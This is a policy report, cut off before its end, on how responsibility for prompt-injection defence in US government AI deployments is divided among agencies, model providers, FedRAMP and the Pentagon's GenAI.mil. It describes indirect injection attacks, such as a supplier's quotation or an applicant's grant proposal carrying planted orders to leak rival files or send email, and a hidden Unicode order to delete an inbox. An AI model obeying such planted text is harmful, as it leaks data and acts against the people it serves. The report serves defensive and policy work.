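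Pentagon workers created more than 103,000 agents and ran 1.1 million sessions in under five weeks, according to a Pentagon official cited in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). That is about 3,000 new agents a day, with an average of about 11 sessions each. Many were probably trivial or abandoned, but no authorizing official could have examined each one.

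Some of the agents can also reach live data. *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026), a Defense Logistics Agency slide deck, describes connecting them directly to the interfaces of a data platform called WDP, so that an agent could "query live datasets alongside uploaded documents". The slides are partly a vision of future uses, and one example is a "Smart Procurement" agent. A supplier could plant an instruction in a quotation that such an agent reads while it has access to procurement data.

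The public documents do not make clear who must secure these agents. Under DISA's division of duties, Google secures the model and the software for building agents, while the customer secures the part it manages. An agent's instructions, data sources and sharing settings seem to fall to the customer, since the user chooses them. But DISA defines mission owners as programme managers in the defence components, and the person who built the agent may be a clerk or a sergeant with no authority to accept risk.

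Normally, the mission owner's authorizing official would still have to issue an ATO for using the product. DISA makes an exception for finished software that already has an enterprise-wide ATO, which every component can reuse. GenAI.mil's scale suggests that it has this kind of ATO. If so, one official accepted the risk of the platform, and the 103,000 agents built later counted as ordinary use of it. Agent Designer was added three months after launch. If DISA treated it as a significant change, an assessor should have tested it, but that test could not have covered the agents built afterward.

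The platform's operator could still limit what all its agents do, for example by letting them read a dataset but not alter it. This would be far more practical than asking three million people to recognize an injection risk.

### The department's AI cybersecurity guidance

In July 2025, the Defense Department issued the second version of its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025). The guide suggests controls for each stage of an AI system's life, and the people responsible for a system choose which are appropriate and feasible. It does not remove the requirement to assess and authorize every system.

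Under this guidance, an AI model does not need its own ATO, but the infrastructure that hosts it does. A team checks the model through a shorter process called "Assess Only" and adds the evidence to the system's authorization package. Adding a model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorization, though the authorizing official can decide otherwise. The official may therefore have to judge from the evidence in the package whether anyone tested the new model for prompt injection.

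The guide lists 23 threats to AI systems in use, including "Injection Attacks", but it doesn't explain that term and never uses the phrase "prompt injection". Its table on development uses "Data Injection" to mean adding hostile data to a training set, which is a different attack. The threats come from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI that the research organization MITRE maintains, and the guide refers readers to it for details.

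Several of the controls it suggests for deployed systems are relevant:

| Control | Possible use against prompt injection |
|---|---|
| Information flow enforcement (AC-4) | Stop the assistant from sending records to outside addresses |
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Give the assistant access to fewer records and tools |
| Input validation (SI-10) | Screen documents before the model reads them |
| Output filtering (SI-15) | Check replies and tool requests before they take effect |
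| System monitoring (SI-4) | Look for unusual queries or actions |

The uses in the right-hand column are interpretations, because the guide lists the controls without explaining how to apply them to planted instructions. It does describe monitoring for hostile queries and data inputs, which is fairly close.

Penetration testing (CA-8) appears in the guide's table for development but not in the one for deployment. This is a problem for a mission owner who rents a finished model, because the provider may have tested the model during development, but an injection attack on the mission owner's assistant depends on documents and tools added afterwards. A team that builds its own assistant can reasonably treat that work as development and apply CA-8, but someone who spends ten minutes in Agent Designer probably won't think of that as development.

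The guide also relies heavily on vulnerability scans, which can find an outdated library but not a model's tendency to follow planted instructions. It also calls for testing AI in realistic, contested conditions, mainly to catch supply chain problems. That testing could include a prompt injection exercise.

The rule for data connections is firmer. If an AI system interacts with another system outside its authorization boundary, an agreement must set out the interaction and who has authority over it. Such an agreement should therefore cover an agent that queries a separate data platform. It could limit the agent to certain records, which would reduce the damage from an attack, but it would not show whether the agent follows instructions in a hostile document.

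In September 2025, the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, announced a five-phase approach to cybersecurity risk that should produce continuously monitored and actively defended systems (Department of War, 2025). The AI guide is still in the Department of War document library. DISA's technical rules for mission owners include the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025), revised in August 2025. It covers the operating system an assistant runs on, not the model's behaviour.

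Neither DISA's list of roles in the provider guide nor the AI guide assigns prompt injection testing to anyone. Both allow it, and an authorizing official could require it before signing an ATO. The department keeps its detailed instructions for the Assess Only process on a website that requires a government smart card, so they could include a requirement that the public can't see.

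## The case for placing injection defence on the agency

Amazon assigns injection defence to the customer, at least on its own cloud. In *Prompt injection security*, part of the Bedrock documentation, AWS takes responsibility for its data centres, its networks and the Bedrock service itself, but says that responsibility for preventing vulnerabilities like prompt injection "lies with the customer". AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies the same general split to its platform for running agents.

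There are good reasons to make the agency responsible for injection defence, even though Amazon has an obvious interest in that answer. Any other would make Amazon responsible for software it didn't write.

### What FedRAMP expects of agencies

FedRAMP's guidance on using a certified service doesn't mention prompt injection, but it also supports placing the defence on the agency. The authorizing official accepts the risk of the integrations the agency enables. FedRAMP wants the agency to decide, before signing, whether the service suits its information, mission, integrations and tolerance for risk. The agency's security plan should then concentrate on what the agency itself implements, configures, operates or inherits, rather than copy the provider's package. For the grant officers' assistant, the plan would have to cover the file search and the email tool, which the provider's package can't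 describe.

The duty continues once the system is running. FedRAMP's *Ongoing Agency Authorization* says agencies are "fully responsible" for understanding how the certified services they use protect federal information, and that an agency that doesn't monitor a service must accept the risk. FedRAMP won't do the monitoring for them. Its *Federal Agencies* says the programme is neither an oversight nor an enforcement body, and warns that OMB, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office audit agency officials who neglect their cloud duties.

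This settles who answers for an integration, but the official who accepts a risk isn't necessarily the person best placed to reduce it. For example, the same official accepts the risk that the locks on the provider's data centre will fail, which the provider is better placed to prevent. To justify placing injection defence on the agency, one has to show that the agency can do things about injection that the provider can't.

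### What the agency knows and controls

The agency knows where its documents come from. It knows that grant proposals come from outside applicants seeking funding and that the programme's rulebook comes from its own lawyers, whereas the provider sees both only as text in a request.

The agency also knows how much harm a mistake would do. Anthropic (2026) made a similar point in March, when NIST asked for comments on the security of AI agents, writing that whether an action is consequential often depends on circumstances that aren't in the model's input. Sending an email is routine for an assistant that books meeting rooms but could be a serious breach for one that reads rival bids.

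Anthropic divides an agent into four layers: the model, its tools, the "harness" (the software that runs the model step by step and carries out its requests) and the environment, which limits what the agent can reach. It argues that the harness and the environment determine how much damage an attack does. Two agents can follow the same planted instruction, but one with stored passwords and wide access to files will do far more harm than one in a closed environment with a couple of narrow tools. An agency that builds on a rented model chooses most of what goes into those outer layers.

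Anthropic sells models, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the other layers, although it concedes that developers still need to make models more resistant to attacks. Others who wrote to NIST agreed that models need outside limits. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, which summarizes more than 80 of the comments, lists Perplexity and the security company CrowdStrike among those who wanted at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model.

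No provider could assess applications as fast as Pentagon staff have built agents on GenAI.mil, let alone reassess them whenever somebody added a tool. On Bedrock, according to AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, neither AWS nor the model developers access customers' prompts and responses. Agencies want this confidentiality, but it means that nobody at AWS will notice a hostile proposal. Automatic filters can still screen the text if the customer sets them up.

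These reasons are strongest when an agency writes its own application, and much weaker for a finished product like Perplexity's, where the provider built the web search that fetches a hostile page.

### The SQL injection comparison

Amazon compares Bedrock to its database services. RDS and Aurora give customers a secure database engine, but customers have to prevent SQL injection in the applications they write. Amazon argues that Bedrock likewise provides a secure foundation, and that customers must prevent prompt injection in their own code.

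SQL injection becomes possible when a program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a user typed. Suppose a benefits website looks up claims by the surname entered in a form. If someone types a surname followed by another piece of command, the database may run that piece as well and return everybody's claims.

The fix for SQL injection is a parameterized query. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname and supplies the surname separately. Because the command is already set, the database treats whatever an attacker types only as a surname to look up.

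It is fair to hold the developer responsible for preventing injection, because the vendor supplies a method that works whatever the user types, and only the developer, who writes the query, can use it.

David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. The argument is that parameterized queries rely on a separation between instructions and data that a language model lacks, because the model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Training the model, marking passages as data and detecting attacks can only add a separation on top of a technology that has none built in. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be properly fixed the way parameterized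 queries fixed SQL injection.

AWS has at times overextended the comparison. Its *Safeguard your generative AI workloads from prompt injections*, last updated in January 2025, likens prompt templates to parameterized queries. A template holds fixed instructions with slots for the user's text, but the application fills those slots before passing the prompt to the model, so the model still receives a single stream. AWS acknowledges in the same post that system prompts "don't provide absolute control". By 2026, in its four principles, AWS described language models as "not security enforcement mechanisms", which is close to David C's view.

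This criticism weakens Amazon's comparison more than its conclusion. Amazon can't accuse customers of neglecting a known fix, because neither side has one. But if no provider can make a model reliably ignore planted instructions, much of the defence has to come from restricting what the model can do, and in an agency's own application the agency sets those restrictions.

The history of SQL injection is less helpful to Amazon's case. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults and approaches. Toolmakers usually set the defaults, which suggests that telling each developer to be careful was not enough.

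### Restricting a misled model

David C would rather treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model they should assume that anyone whose text reaches it can use every tool it has, and use ordinary software to set fixed limits on what it can do.

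David C recommends that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While reading a proposal, the grant assistant could do only what the applicant could, so it could see that application but not the rivals' files, and it couldn't send email from the officer's account.

AWS published a detailed example of such limits in August 2026. In AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a sales department and a finance department share one assistant:

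1. An employee signs in and receives a signed token that records their department.
2. The assistant has no access of its own to the customer database, so it exchanges the token for temporary credentials, which last 15 minutes.
3. Amazon's access system checks each database request against the department in those credentials.
4. If an injected instruction makes the assistant request finance records for someone in sales, the access system refuses.

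These access rules don't depend on the model's judgement, and a developer can test them like any others. They don't cover the department filter for document searches, which is in the assistant's own code because the access system can't check it. AWS suggests separate document collections where an organization needs stricter isolation.

The design would also give the grant office only limited protection, because an officer may be entitled to read every application in the programme. An assistant with exactly the officer's rights could still fetch the rivals' details. David C's recommended rule would prevent this, because it depends on who wrote the text and not on who asked the question. But it would also stop the officer from asking how one proposal compares with the others, which is a reasonable use of an assistant. The agency is much better placed than Amazon to decide whether that comparison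 is worth the risk.

AWS recommends that a person make the final decision on high-consequence actions, such as sending sensitive information outside the organization, but warns that reviewers will start to approve by reflex if every action needs approval. The agency therefore also has to choose the few actions that require a person's approval.

Limiting the assistant's tools won't stop a planted instruction from distorting the summary. The officer could read the proposal, but the assistant was supposed to save that work. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

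Government guidance is similarly cautious. In May, CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, issued joint advice on AI agents with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary (2026), organizations should introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks and enforce strict privilege controls. The advice is also meant for agent designers and developers, so it doesn't excuse providers. But only the agency using a model can decide that a task is too risky to give it.

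### Amazon's list of remedies

The Bedrock documentation lists measures for customers to take against prompt injection. Many resemble the defences websites use against SQL injection, but some work much less well on a language model.

| Remedy | Does it carry over from SQL injection? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Partly | It works for fields with a fixed format, but not for prose |
| Escaping or removing special characters | Barely | An attack can consist of ordinary words |
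| Parameterized queries | No | They protect a database behind the assistant, but a prompt has no equivalent |
| Least privilege | Yes | It limits the damage however the attacker misled the model |
| Security testing | Partly | It can find weaknesses but can't show that none remain |
| Guardrails | Loosely, from web firewalls | They may catch an attack, but an attacker can reword it |

Validation can restrict a form field to an eight-digit case number, which leaves no room for an instruction, but a grant proposal has to contain sentences. Escaping works on databases because certain characters, such as quotation marks, have a special meaning in a command, and a program can neutralize them. English has no such characters, and a sentence like "Please forward the other applications" is dangerous because of what it means.

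Removing characters does help against orders written in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard set of codes for text, includes some that many models can read. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* gives the example of an email that looks harmless but contains a hidden order to delete the inbox. Software can strip these characters, but AWS found that a commonly suggested Java routine can create new hidden characters as it removes the old ones, so the program has to repeat the process until nothing changes. Stripping them would not stop an applicant who wrote the same order in tiny pale type.

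Least privilege, which was a second line of defence against SQL injection behind the parameterized query, becomes the main defence against prompt injection. AWS advised in April 2026 that customers should assume an agent can do anything its permissions allow, and set those permissions by how much harm they could accept. An agent that only needs to read a table shouldn't be able to delete entries, because an attacker could direct it to do so.

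Static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, can find the places where a program pastes a user's text into a database command, and these stay fixed once a developer corrects them. AWS notes that for an agent, the same analysis shows which tools are available but not which ones the agent will call. Testers learn more by planting instructions in documents and watching what the agent does. AWS recommends repeating such tests as models, prompts and tools change. The agency will know when it has added a tool, but it may need the provider to tell it when the model has changed.

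Bedrock Guardrails is a set of optional filters, one of which looks for prompt attacks. The customer has to switch that filter on, choose how strict it is, and decide whether it blocks an attack or only reports it. According to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, two of the commands that send text to a model also require the customer to tag the user's text. Without tags, the filter doesn't look for prompt attacks.

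The tags make it easy to leave the wrong text unscreened. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* gives the example of an application that combines a system prompt, search results from trusted documents and a user's question, and suggests that the customer may need to screen only the question. A developer who copied this for the grant office would screen the honest officer's question but not the applicant's proposal. Screening only the question is sound when the documents are trustworthy, but AWS has no way of knowing which ones are.

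In June, AWS announced an easier way to have the filters check what goes into an agent's tools and what comes back (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). An agency could use this to screen proposals as the assistant retrieves them.

David C warns against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Amazon's filter is more sophisticated than a list because it uses Amazon's own small AI models to classify the text. An agency can point the filter at the right documents and set it to its strictest level, but how many planted instructions it catches will still depend largely on how well Amazon built it.

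## The case for holding model and platform providers responsible

Only the provider can improve its filters or retrain its model. Training the model to resist a new kind of prompt injection protects every agency that uses the model, while an agency's own workaround protects only one application.

The provider is also better placed to measure how vulnerable its model is to prompt injection. It can attack the model thousands of times before release and count how often the attacks succeed. An agency that never sees the results has to guess or repeat the tests at its own expense. If the product is a finished assistant, the provider also wrote the system prompt, built the connectors and chose the default settings, and the agency may be unable to change them.

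Under this view, agencies can also have responsibilities. It is most convincing if providers must answer for the parts they build and disclose the weaknesses they can't remove. An industry group set out this kind of division of responsibility in May.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. Its main principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party.

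The framework illustrates this with a company chatbot connected to a customer database. When a prompt injection attack gets past the chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal information, four parties each bear some responsibility.

| Party | What it is accountable for |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The base model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and documenting known weaknesses in the model card, a published description of the model |
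| Cloud or AI platform provider | Protections in the infrastructure that contain the damage, such as keeping customers' processes apart |
| Application developer | Guardrails, input validation, and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal information |
| Deploying organization | Classifying the data, defining what the chatbot may access, and having incident response procedures |

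The coalition expects that without such a division, the model provider will blame the configuration, the cloud provider will blame the customer, and the application team will blame the model. Under the framework, each party has to fix its own layer, so a model provider is still responsible for a model that is easy to mislead, even if a developer was careless with the database. Amazon, by contrast, leaves it to the customer to prevent prompt injection.

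The framework still leaves agencies with a good deal of responsibility. An agency that writes its own assistant is both the application developer and the deploying organization. In the grant office example, the agency would be responsible for letting the assistant search rival applicants' files and send email without approval. The model provider would be responsible for how readily the model followed the applicant's instructions, and for whether its documentation had warned of this.

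The framework also lists the evidence each party should be able to produce. For a model provider, this includes red-team results, which a FedRAMP package may summarize in one sentence. The *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers* from the Cloud Security Alliance, another industry group, recommend independent assessments at least once a year and after significant changes. These assessments would help agencies most if providers counted a new model version as a significant change.

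Neither document binds a provider by itself. The Coalition for Secure AI says its framework sets no consequences for failure and leaves them to regulation, contracts and governance policy. FedRAMP's *Shared Responsibilities* says an agency's contract may require additional materials or capabilities from a provider. An agency could therefore ask for prompt injection test results with every new model version, but a small agency buying a standard product may lack the bargaining power to get them.

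### Who answers for each part of the prompt

An appendix to the framework divides the prompt into parts by source and assigns each part to whoever is responsible for the state of that input. The responsible party depends on the kind of service.

| Part of the prompt | Rented infrastructure | Platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's question | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
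| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Agent's planning and tool-calling prompts | Customer | Agent platform provider | Application developer |
| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

The company that sells finished software is normally the application developer, so the customer is responsible only for what its users type. If the grant office bought such a product, the seller would be responsible for the hostile proposal once the assistant retrieved it. The office would be responsible itself if it ran its own model on rented servers.

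The platform column matters most to agencies that call a hosted model from their own programs, and its entry for retrieved documents is "Shared". Indirect injection usually enters through those documents, yet the framework does not apply its principle of one accountable party to them. An agency and its provider could both accept the framework and still disagree about who should have screened the proposal.

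Accountability also shifts as an agent acts more independently. When a person starts every action, the user or the user's organization is mainly accountable. When the agent carries out plans that a person approves or supervises, the developer is mainly accountable. When the agent works alone within its domain, the developer and the agent platform's provider share accountability.

Pentagon staff built 103,000 agents with Agent Designer on GenAI.mil. If Agent Designer counts as a platform, Google is accountable for those agents' planning and tool-calling prompts, according to the table. The staff and their organizations would still be accountable for the data and tasks they chose.

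### Microsoft's two statements

Microsoft has described its customers' responsibility for prompt injection in two ways that are hard to reconcile.

Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* makes the company responsible for AI infrastructure, model hosting and "platform-level safeguards". Customers remain accountable for how they apply AI, including "mitigating prompt injection risks", with no exception for finished products.

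According to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, the company "assumes operational responsibility for the full application stack" of finished products such as Copilot, including safety systems and "plugin governance". Customers who build on Azure OpenAI, however, are responsible for their applications' design, safety systems and plugin settings.

The statements could both hold if running a defence is separate from being responsible for the result. Microsoft would then run Copilot's defences, which customers can't rebuild, and customers would be responsible when those defences failed. A more generous reading is that the first statement is a loose summary written mainly with custom applications in mind. Microsoft's more detailed AI responsibility model supports this reading, since security duties in it generally fall on whoever performs the task. In Copilot, Microsoft has to inspect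 the text that goes into the prompt and the traffic with plugins and connectors.

*AI Security Ideogram* (Ailani and Abdelaal, 2025), a post on Microsoft's own blog, lists protection against indirect prompt injection as built into Copilot. For other companies' finished products, it assigns that protection to the seller. For custom applications, it says the customer configures the defences and Microsoft supplies "platform signals". It makes plugin developers responsible for securing their own plugins.

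Suppose the grants agency buys Copilot and only switches on a connector to its officers' mailboxes. It still has several things to do:

- It decides who gets the connector and for what work.
- It controls which records each officer can open. Copilot can reach whatever the user is authorized to view, so an instruction hidden in an email could potentially reach the same records.
- It trains the officers, sets the rules for use and makes sure that somebody reviews the output.
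- It checks who made the connector, since Microsoft's responsibility is much less clear if another company or the agency itself wrote it.

These steps can limit the damage, but none of them makes the model less likely to obey a hostile email. When the connector is Microsoft's own, Microsoft has to provide that part of the defence. Microsoft also recommends that organizations begin with finished products because this minimizes the responsibility they take on and the expertise they need. It cannot reasonably sell Copilot on that basis and then leave defence against prompt injection to the buyer.

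A provider can also limit what a misled model does. Microsoft (2025) describes hardened system prompts, a technique called Spotlighting that isolates untrusted text, and tools that detect attacks. It also describes measures to reduce the impact of successful attacks, including asking for the user's consent. In the last section, such limits were the agency's job because the agency had built the application, but the provider can build many of them into a finished product.

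### FedRAMP's vulnerability rules

Certified providers also have duties under FedRAMP's rules, whatever they promise on their product pages. FedRAMP takes its definition of a vulnerability from federal law, which covers "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help defeat the controls protecting a system or its information. FedRAMP adds that this includes misconfigurations, exposures and all other potential weaknesses in protection, intentional or not.

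A vulnerability is "internet-reachable" if a payload from the public internet might trigger it, even when the vulnerable component has no direct connection to the internet. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) gives SQL injection as the classic example. A database may be on a private network behind a firewall, but an attacker's text can still reach it through the application in front of it. Such text can reach a model in much the same way, through the emailed proposals or web pages it reads.

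A provider that finds a vulnerability in its offering has to take several steps:

1. It evaluates whether an attacker could reach the flaw from the internet and would be likely to exploit it.
2. It rates the likely harm to agencies from N0, for practically none, to N5, for a debilitating effect on more than one agency. FedRAMP recommends finishing the evaluation within seven days at Class B, five at Class C and two at Class D.
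3. It reduces the risk. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) recommends gradual partial mitigation where a full fix isn't possible.
4. It reports its work to FedRAMP and its agency customers at least monthly.

The shortest deadlines apply to flaws that are both reachable from the internet and likely to be exploited. The deadlines are counted from the end of the evaluation, and a provider meets them by mitigating the flaw enough to lower its rating.

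| Rating | Likely effect | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | Debilitating for more than one agency | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours |
| N4 | Debilitating for one agency or disruptive for several | 8 days | 4 days | 2 days |
| N3 | Disruptive for one agency | 32 days | 16 days | 8 days |
| N2 | Narrow effect on one or more agencies | 96 days | 48 days | 24 days |

Providers must detect and respond to vulnerabilities, but these particular deadlines are recommendations. Even so, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said in July that companies unable to fix a known, exploitable, internet-facing flaw within days didn't belong in the federal market (Nextgov, *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out*, 2026), though he announced no new enforcement.

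The vulnerability rules become mandatory for all certified services on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026) moved the date up from a planned June 2027 after CISA issued a binding directive on urgent security updates. Until 7 March 2027, a provider that isn't ready can keep its certification under a corrective action plan, with notice to all agencies. After that, FedRAMP intends to revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules.

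### Whether a model's susceptibility counts

Neither set of vulnerability rules mentions prompt injection, and FedRAMP doesn't appear to have ruled on whether a model's susceptibility to it counts as a vulnerability. FedRAMP's definitions mention generative AI only to stop providers from presenting a model's output as a factual record of a system's state.

The wording favours counting a model's tendency to follow planted text as a vulnerability, because that tendency is an attribute of software and can help an applicant get around the access controls that keep rivals' files private. FedRAMP has also told providers to look beyond catalogued software flaws, and its advice on partial mitigation suits a weakness that nobody can fully remove. Microsoft publishes severity ratings for common types of vulnerability in AI systems, so parts of the industry already treat some weaknesses in AI as security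 flaws.

There are also good arguments against counting it, at least for a bare model endpoint. FedRAMP defines a flaw as likely exploitable only if an attacker would probably cause harm "within the cloud service offering". In the grant office, the email leaves through the agency's own tool, which is outside the offering. A provider could add, as in Amazon's comparison, that the database isn't to blame when a customer's website allows SQL injection. An agency could answer that the model's hijacked response is itself a harm within the offering, and the definition doesn't settle the point.

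Providers also can't easily rate the harm a prompt injection flaw could cause, because they may not know which tools their customers have connected. FedRAMP recommends treating an unknown effect as debilitating until proven otherwise, which would mean a rating of N4 or N5. It also recommends that providers at Classes C and D treat an internet-reachable, likely exploitable flaw at those ratings as a reportable incident until they reduce it. Read literally, these recommendations could leave every hosted model with a permanently open incident, which FedRAMP almost certainly didn't intend.

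A provider might try to avoid this by adding a filter. Under FedRAMP's guidance, a flaw no longer counts as internet-reachable once something intercepts the harmful payloads before the vulnerable component processes them. FedRAMP doesn't specify how many payloads a filter may miss. This omission matters little for an attack with a fixed format, but a prompt injection filter may stop one wording and miss another. A provider with a mediocre filter could therefore claim the longer deadlines, which for an N4 flaw at Class C are eight days instead of four.

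There is a strong case for counting susceptibility to prompt injection as a vulnerability in a finished assistant with its own web search or mailbox connector, because the provider built everything that connects the hostile text to the harm. FedRAMP's general definition of a vulnerability probably also covers susceptibility in a model endpoint, but FedRAMP's shortest deadlines may not apply there.

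Disclosure may help agencies more than the deadlines do. A provider that hasn't fully mitigated a vulnerability within 192 days of evaluating it must list it as an "accepted vulnerability", explain why, give its current rating and add anything else it decides will responsibly help agencies manage the risk. Susceptibility to prompt injection would almost certainly end up on that list, giving agencies something close to the warning that the Coalition for Secure AI wants in model cards. But FedRAMP advises agencies that they generally need to review only accepted vulnerabilities rated above N2, so a provider could limit attention to the warning by rating the vulnerability N2 or lower.

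### Reporting a successful attack

A successful attack is easier to classify than a weakness. Under FedRAMP's definitions, an event that jeopardizes the confidentiality or integrity of information without lawful authority is an incident. The provider must report it if it affects, or is likely to affect, federal customer data, meaning anything an agency or its users supply to the service. An injected instruction that leaks a case file fits this description, and one that corrupts a stored record probably does too.

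FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* (2026) sets deadlines for a provider's first report to FedRAMP and the affected agencies. For incidents rated N3 to N5, the provider has six hours at Class B, one hour at Class C and 15 minutes at Class D. If it doesn't promptly estimate a rating, it must treat the incident as N5. Later reports must include the root cause as far as the provider knows it, so they could identify a planted instruction as the cause.

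These deadlines are requirements, unlike the mitigation deadlines. They already apply to new 20x certifications and will apply to all other certified providers at Class B and above from 1 January 2027. Existing 20x providers have a grace period until their first independent assessment starting after that date, and Rev5 providers have one until 1 June 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that providers rehearse, and a rehearsal that began with a poisoned document would test whether their staff recognize an injection attack.

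The time limit starts only when the provider identifies the incident. With Copilot, Microsoft runs the systems that retrieve the email and produce the answer, so it has a reasonable chance of noticing an attack. With the grant office's own assistant, the provider sees a long prompt and an ordinary-looking request to use a tool. The message sent to a stranger would appear in the agency's mail logs, so the agency would probably have to find the attack and tell the provider.

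### The providers' reply

Providers can answer that no one knows how to make a model immune, as David C also said, so punishing a company for failing to do it would be unfair. They can also point out that the harm depends on what customers connect to the model. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* describes simulated attacks that the company offers developers to measure an application's susceptibility. A provider that had to pay for every successful attack would in effect be insuring software it had never seen.

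Neither the Coalition for Secure AI nor FedRAMP asks providers to guarantee that attacks will fail, though the point about immunity would be a good argument against such a demand. The coalition wants providers to take responsibility for the model's susceptibility and document it, and FedRAMP's rules allow for flaws that a provider can reduce but not eliminate. Some providers already publish scores for how well their models resist injection, so it is clearly possible to measure the weakness and tell customers about it.

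The argument about customers' choices is strong when an agency builds on a bare endpoint and gives the model powerful tools, but much weaker when the provider designed the tools, switched them on by default or advertised them as safe for government work. Even with an endpoint, the agency chooses its safeguards partly based on how the model behaves, and the provider can replace the model while the agency's code stays the same. An agency can't fairly be held responsible for a change in the model's resistance to prompt injection if nobody told it about the change.

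## Whether existing controls suffice or AI-specific ones are needed

FedRAMP's rules never mention prompt injection, so an agency and its provider can both comply without anyone testing for it. One response is to keep the current rules and apply the existing controls properly to AI applications. Another is to write requirements that explicitly cover prompt injection. An agency can't simply decide this for itself, because FedRAMP limits what agencies may demand from a certified provider.

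### The case for the existing controls

Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), both NIST staff, told an online audience in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* that the controls for AI systems "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software". In *COSAiS Use Cases*, NIST reasons that an AI system's security depends heavily on the infrastructure it runs on, and that many organizations already know how to plan and assess these controls.

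The agency could protect the grant officers' assistant with controls that the Defense Department's AI guide suggests for deployed systems, such as least privilege and input validation. It could use them to narrow the assistant's search, block outside email and screen proposals. The agency also sets the parameters for penetration testing (CA-8) of its own system, so it can tell testers to upload proposals with planted instructions every time someone adds a tool to the assistant.

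The agency needs no new rule or permission for any of this, and it needs the provider's help only, perhaps, with the screening. General controls also don't go out of date when attackers change their methods, whereas a requirement written around hidden text in documents might miss the same attack in an image or a recording.

Supporters of this view also worry about every agency writing its own AI requirements. A provider with 30 agency customers might have to answer 30 questionnaires about prompt injection, each with its own definitions and test.

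### The presumption of adequacy

The main legal protection against duplicate reviews is the presumption that the assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate for an agency's own authorization to operate (ATO). Young explained that this presumption lasts only while the provider meets its continuing obligations.

The presumption of adequacy also applies when one cloud product is built on another. If a company sells an assistant that runs on a certified model service, the assistant's reviewers should presume that the service's earlier assessment was adequate. This saves a lot of work, but a missing prompt injection test can then go unnoticed at each later stage.

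People can reasonably disagree about how much the presumption covers. A provider could argue that an adequate assessment is complete, so an agency that asks for injection tests is questioning FedRAMP's judgement. An agency could answer that it accepts the assessor's findings, but that they don't cover prompt injection. Young described FedRAMP approval as showing that someone has assessed the product's security and that it is "presumptively adequate for use", which favours the provider. But Young also wrote that approval isn't an endorsement, and agency heads remain legally responsible for security.

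To overcome the presumption, an agency must have a demonstrable need for more than the package provides or find the package "wholly or substantially deficient". If it then does further work and issues a new authorization, it must record why it found the old package deficient and tell FedRAMP. FedRAMP's director decides whether the agency's needs justify more FedRAMP work on a revised package.

The presumption does not apply to software an agency writes itself, so the grants agency can test its own assistant with attacks as often as it likes without having to overcome the presumption.

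### What an agency may ask of a provider

FedRAMP turned the presumption into specific rules for agencies in June 2026. They distinguish between asking for something and requiring it.

| What the agency does | What FedRAMP's rules demand |
|---|---|
| Asks a general question about the certification data, or asks for clarification | Nothing |
| Requests information or materials beyond what FedRAMP requires | The agency must notify FedRAMP afterwards |
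| Requires such information or materials | The agency head or an authorized delegate must first determine that there is a demonstrable need, and notify FedRAMP |

The final rule headed "No Additional Security Requirements" is narrower than its heading, restricting only demands for additional information or materials. FedRAMP's May preview would have barred additional security requirements without a demonstrable need. The final rule clearly covers an agency's request for a report of the provider's injection tests, but it doesn't clearly forbid an agency from asking the provider to block more attacks.

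FedRAMP also bars agencies from insisting on a particular certification type unless they demonstrate a need for it. An agency that trusted Rev5's documented red-team exercises more than the 20x indicators would have to show such a need before it could refuse to consider 20x products.

FedRAMP also lets agencies use contracts to require additional materials or capabilities. In the May preview, FedRAMP's *The Shared Responsibility Model* gave the example of an agency that wants monitoring reports monthly instead of quarterly, and encouraged such terms, especially if they benefit other agencies. An agency may not sign a contract that stops the provider from following FedRAMP's rules, for example by making the agency the only recipient of information about the service's flaws. If an agency did, FedRAMP would have to revoke the service's certification and refer the matter to the agency's inspector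 general.

This guidance is hard to reconcile with the rule on demonstrable need, since agencies usually impose requirements through contracts. Perhaps FedRAMP sees a contract term as a bargain the provider is free to refuse. The safest course for an agency is to make the finding of demonstrable need before negotiating the term.

### The case for naming the attack

The controls can reach prompt injection, but it doesn't follow that anyone will use them that way. Suppose an assessor reviews the grant assistant without thinking about injection:

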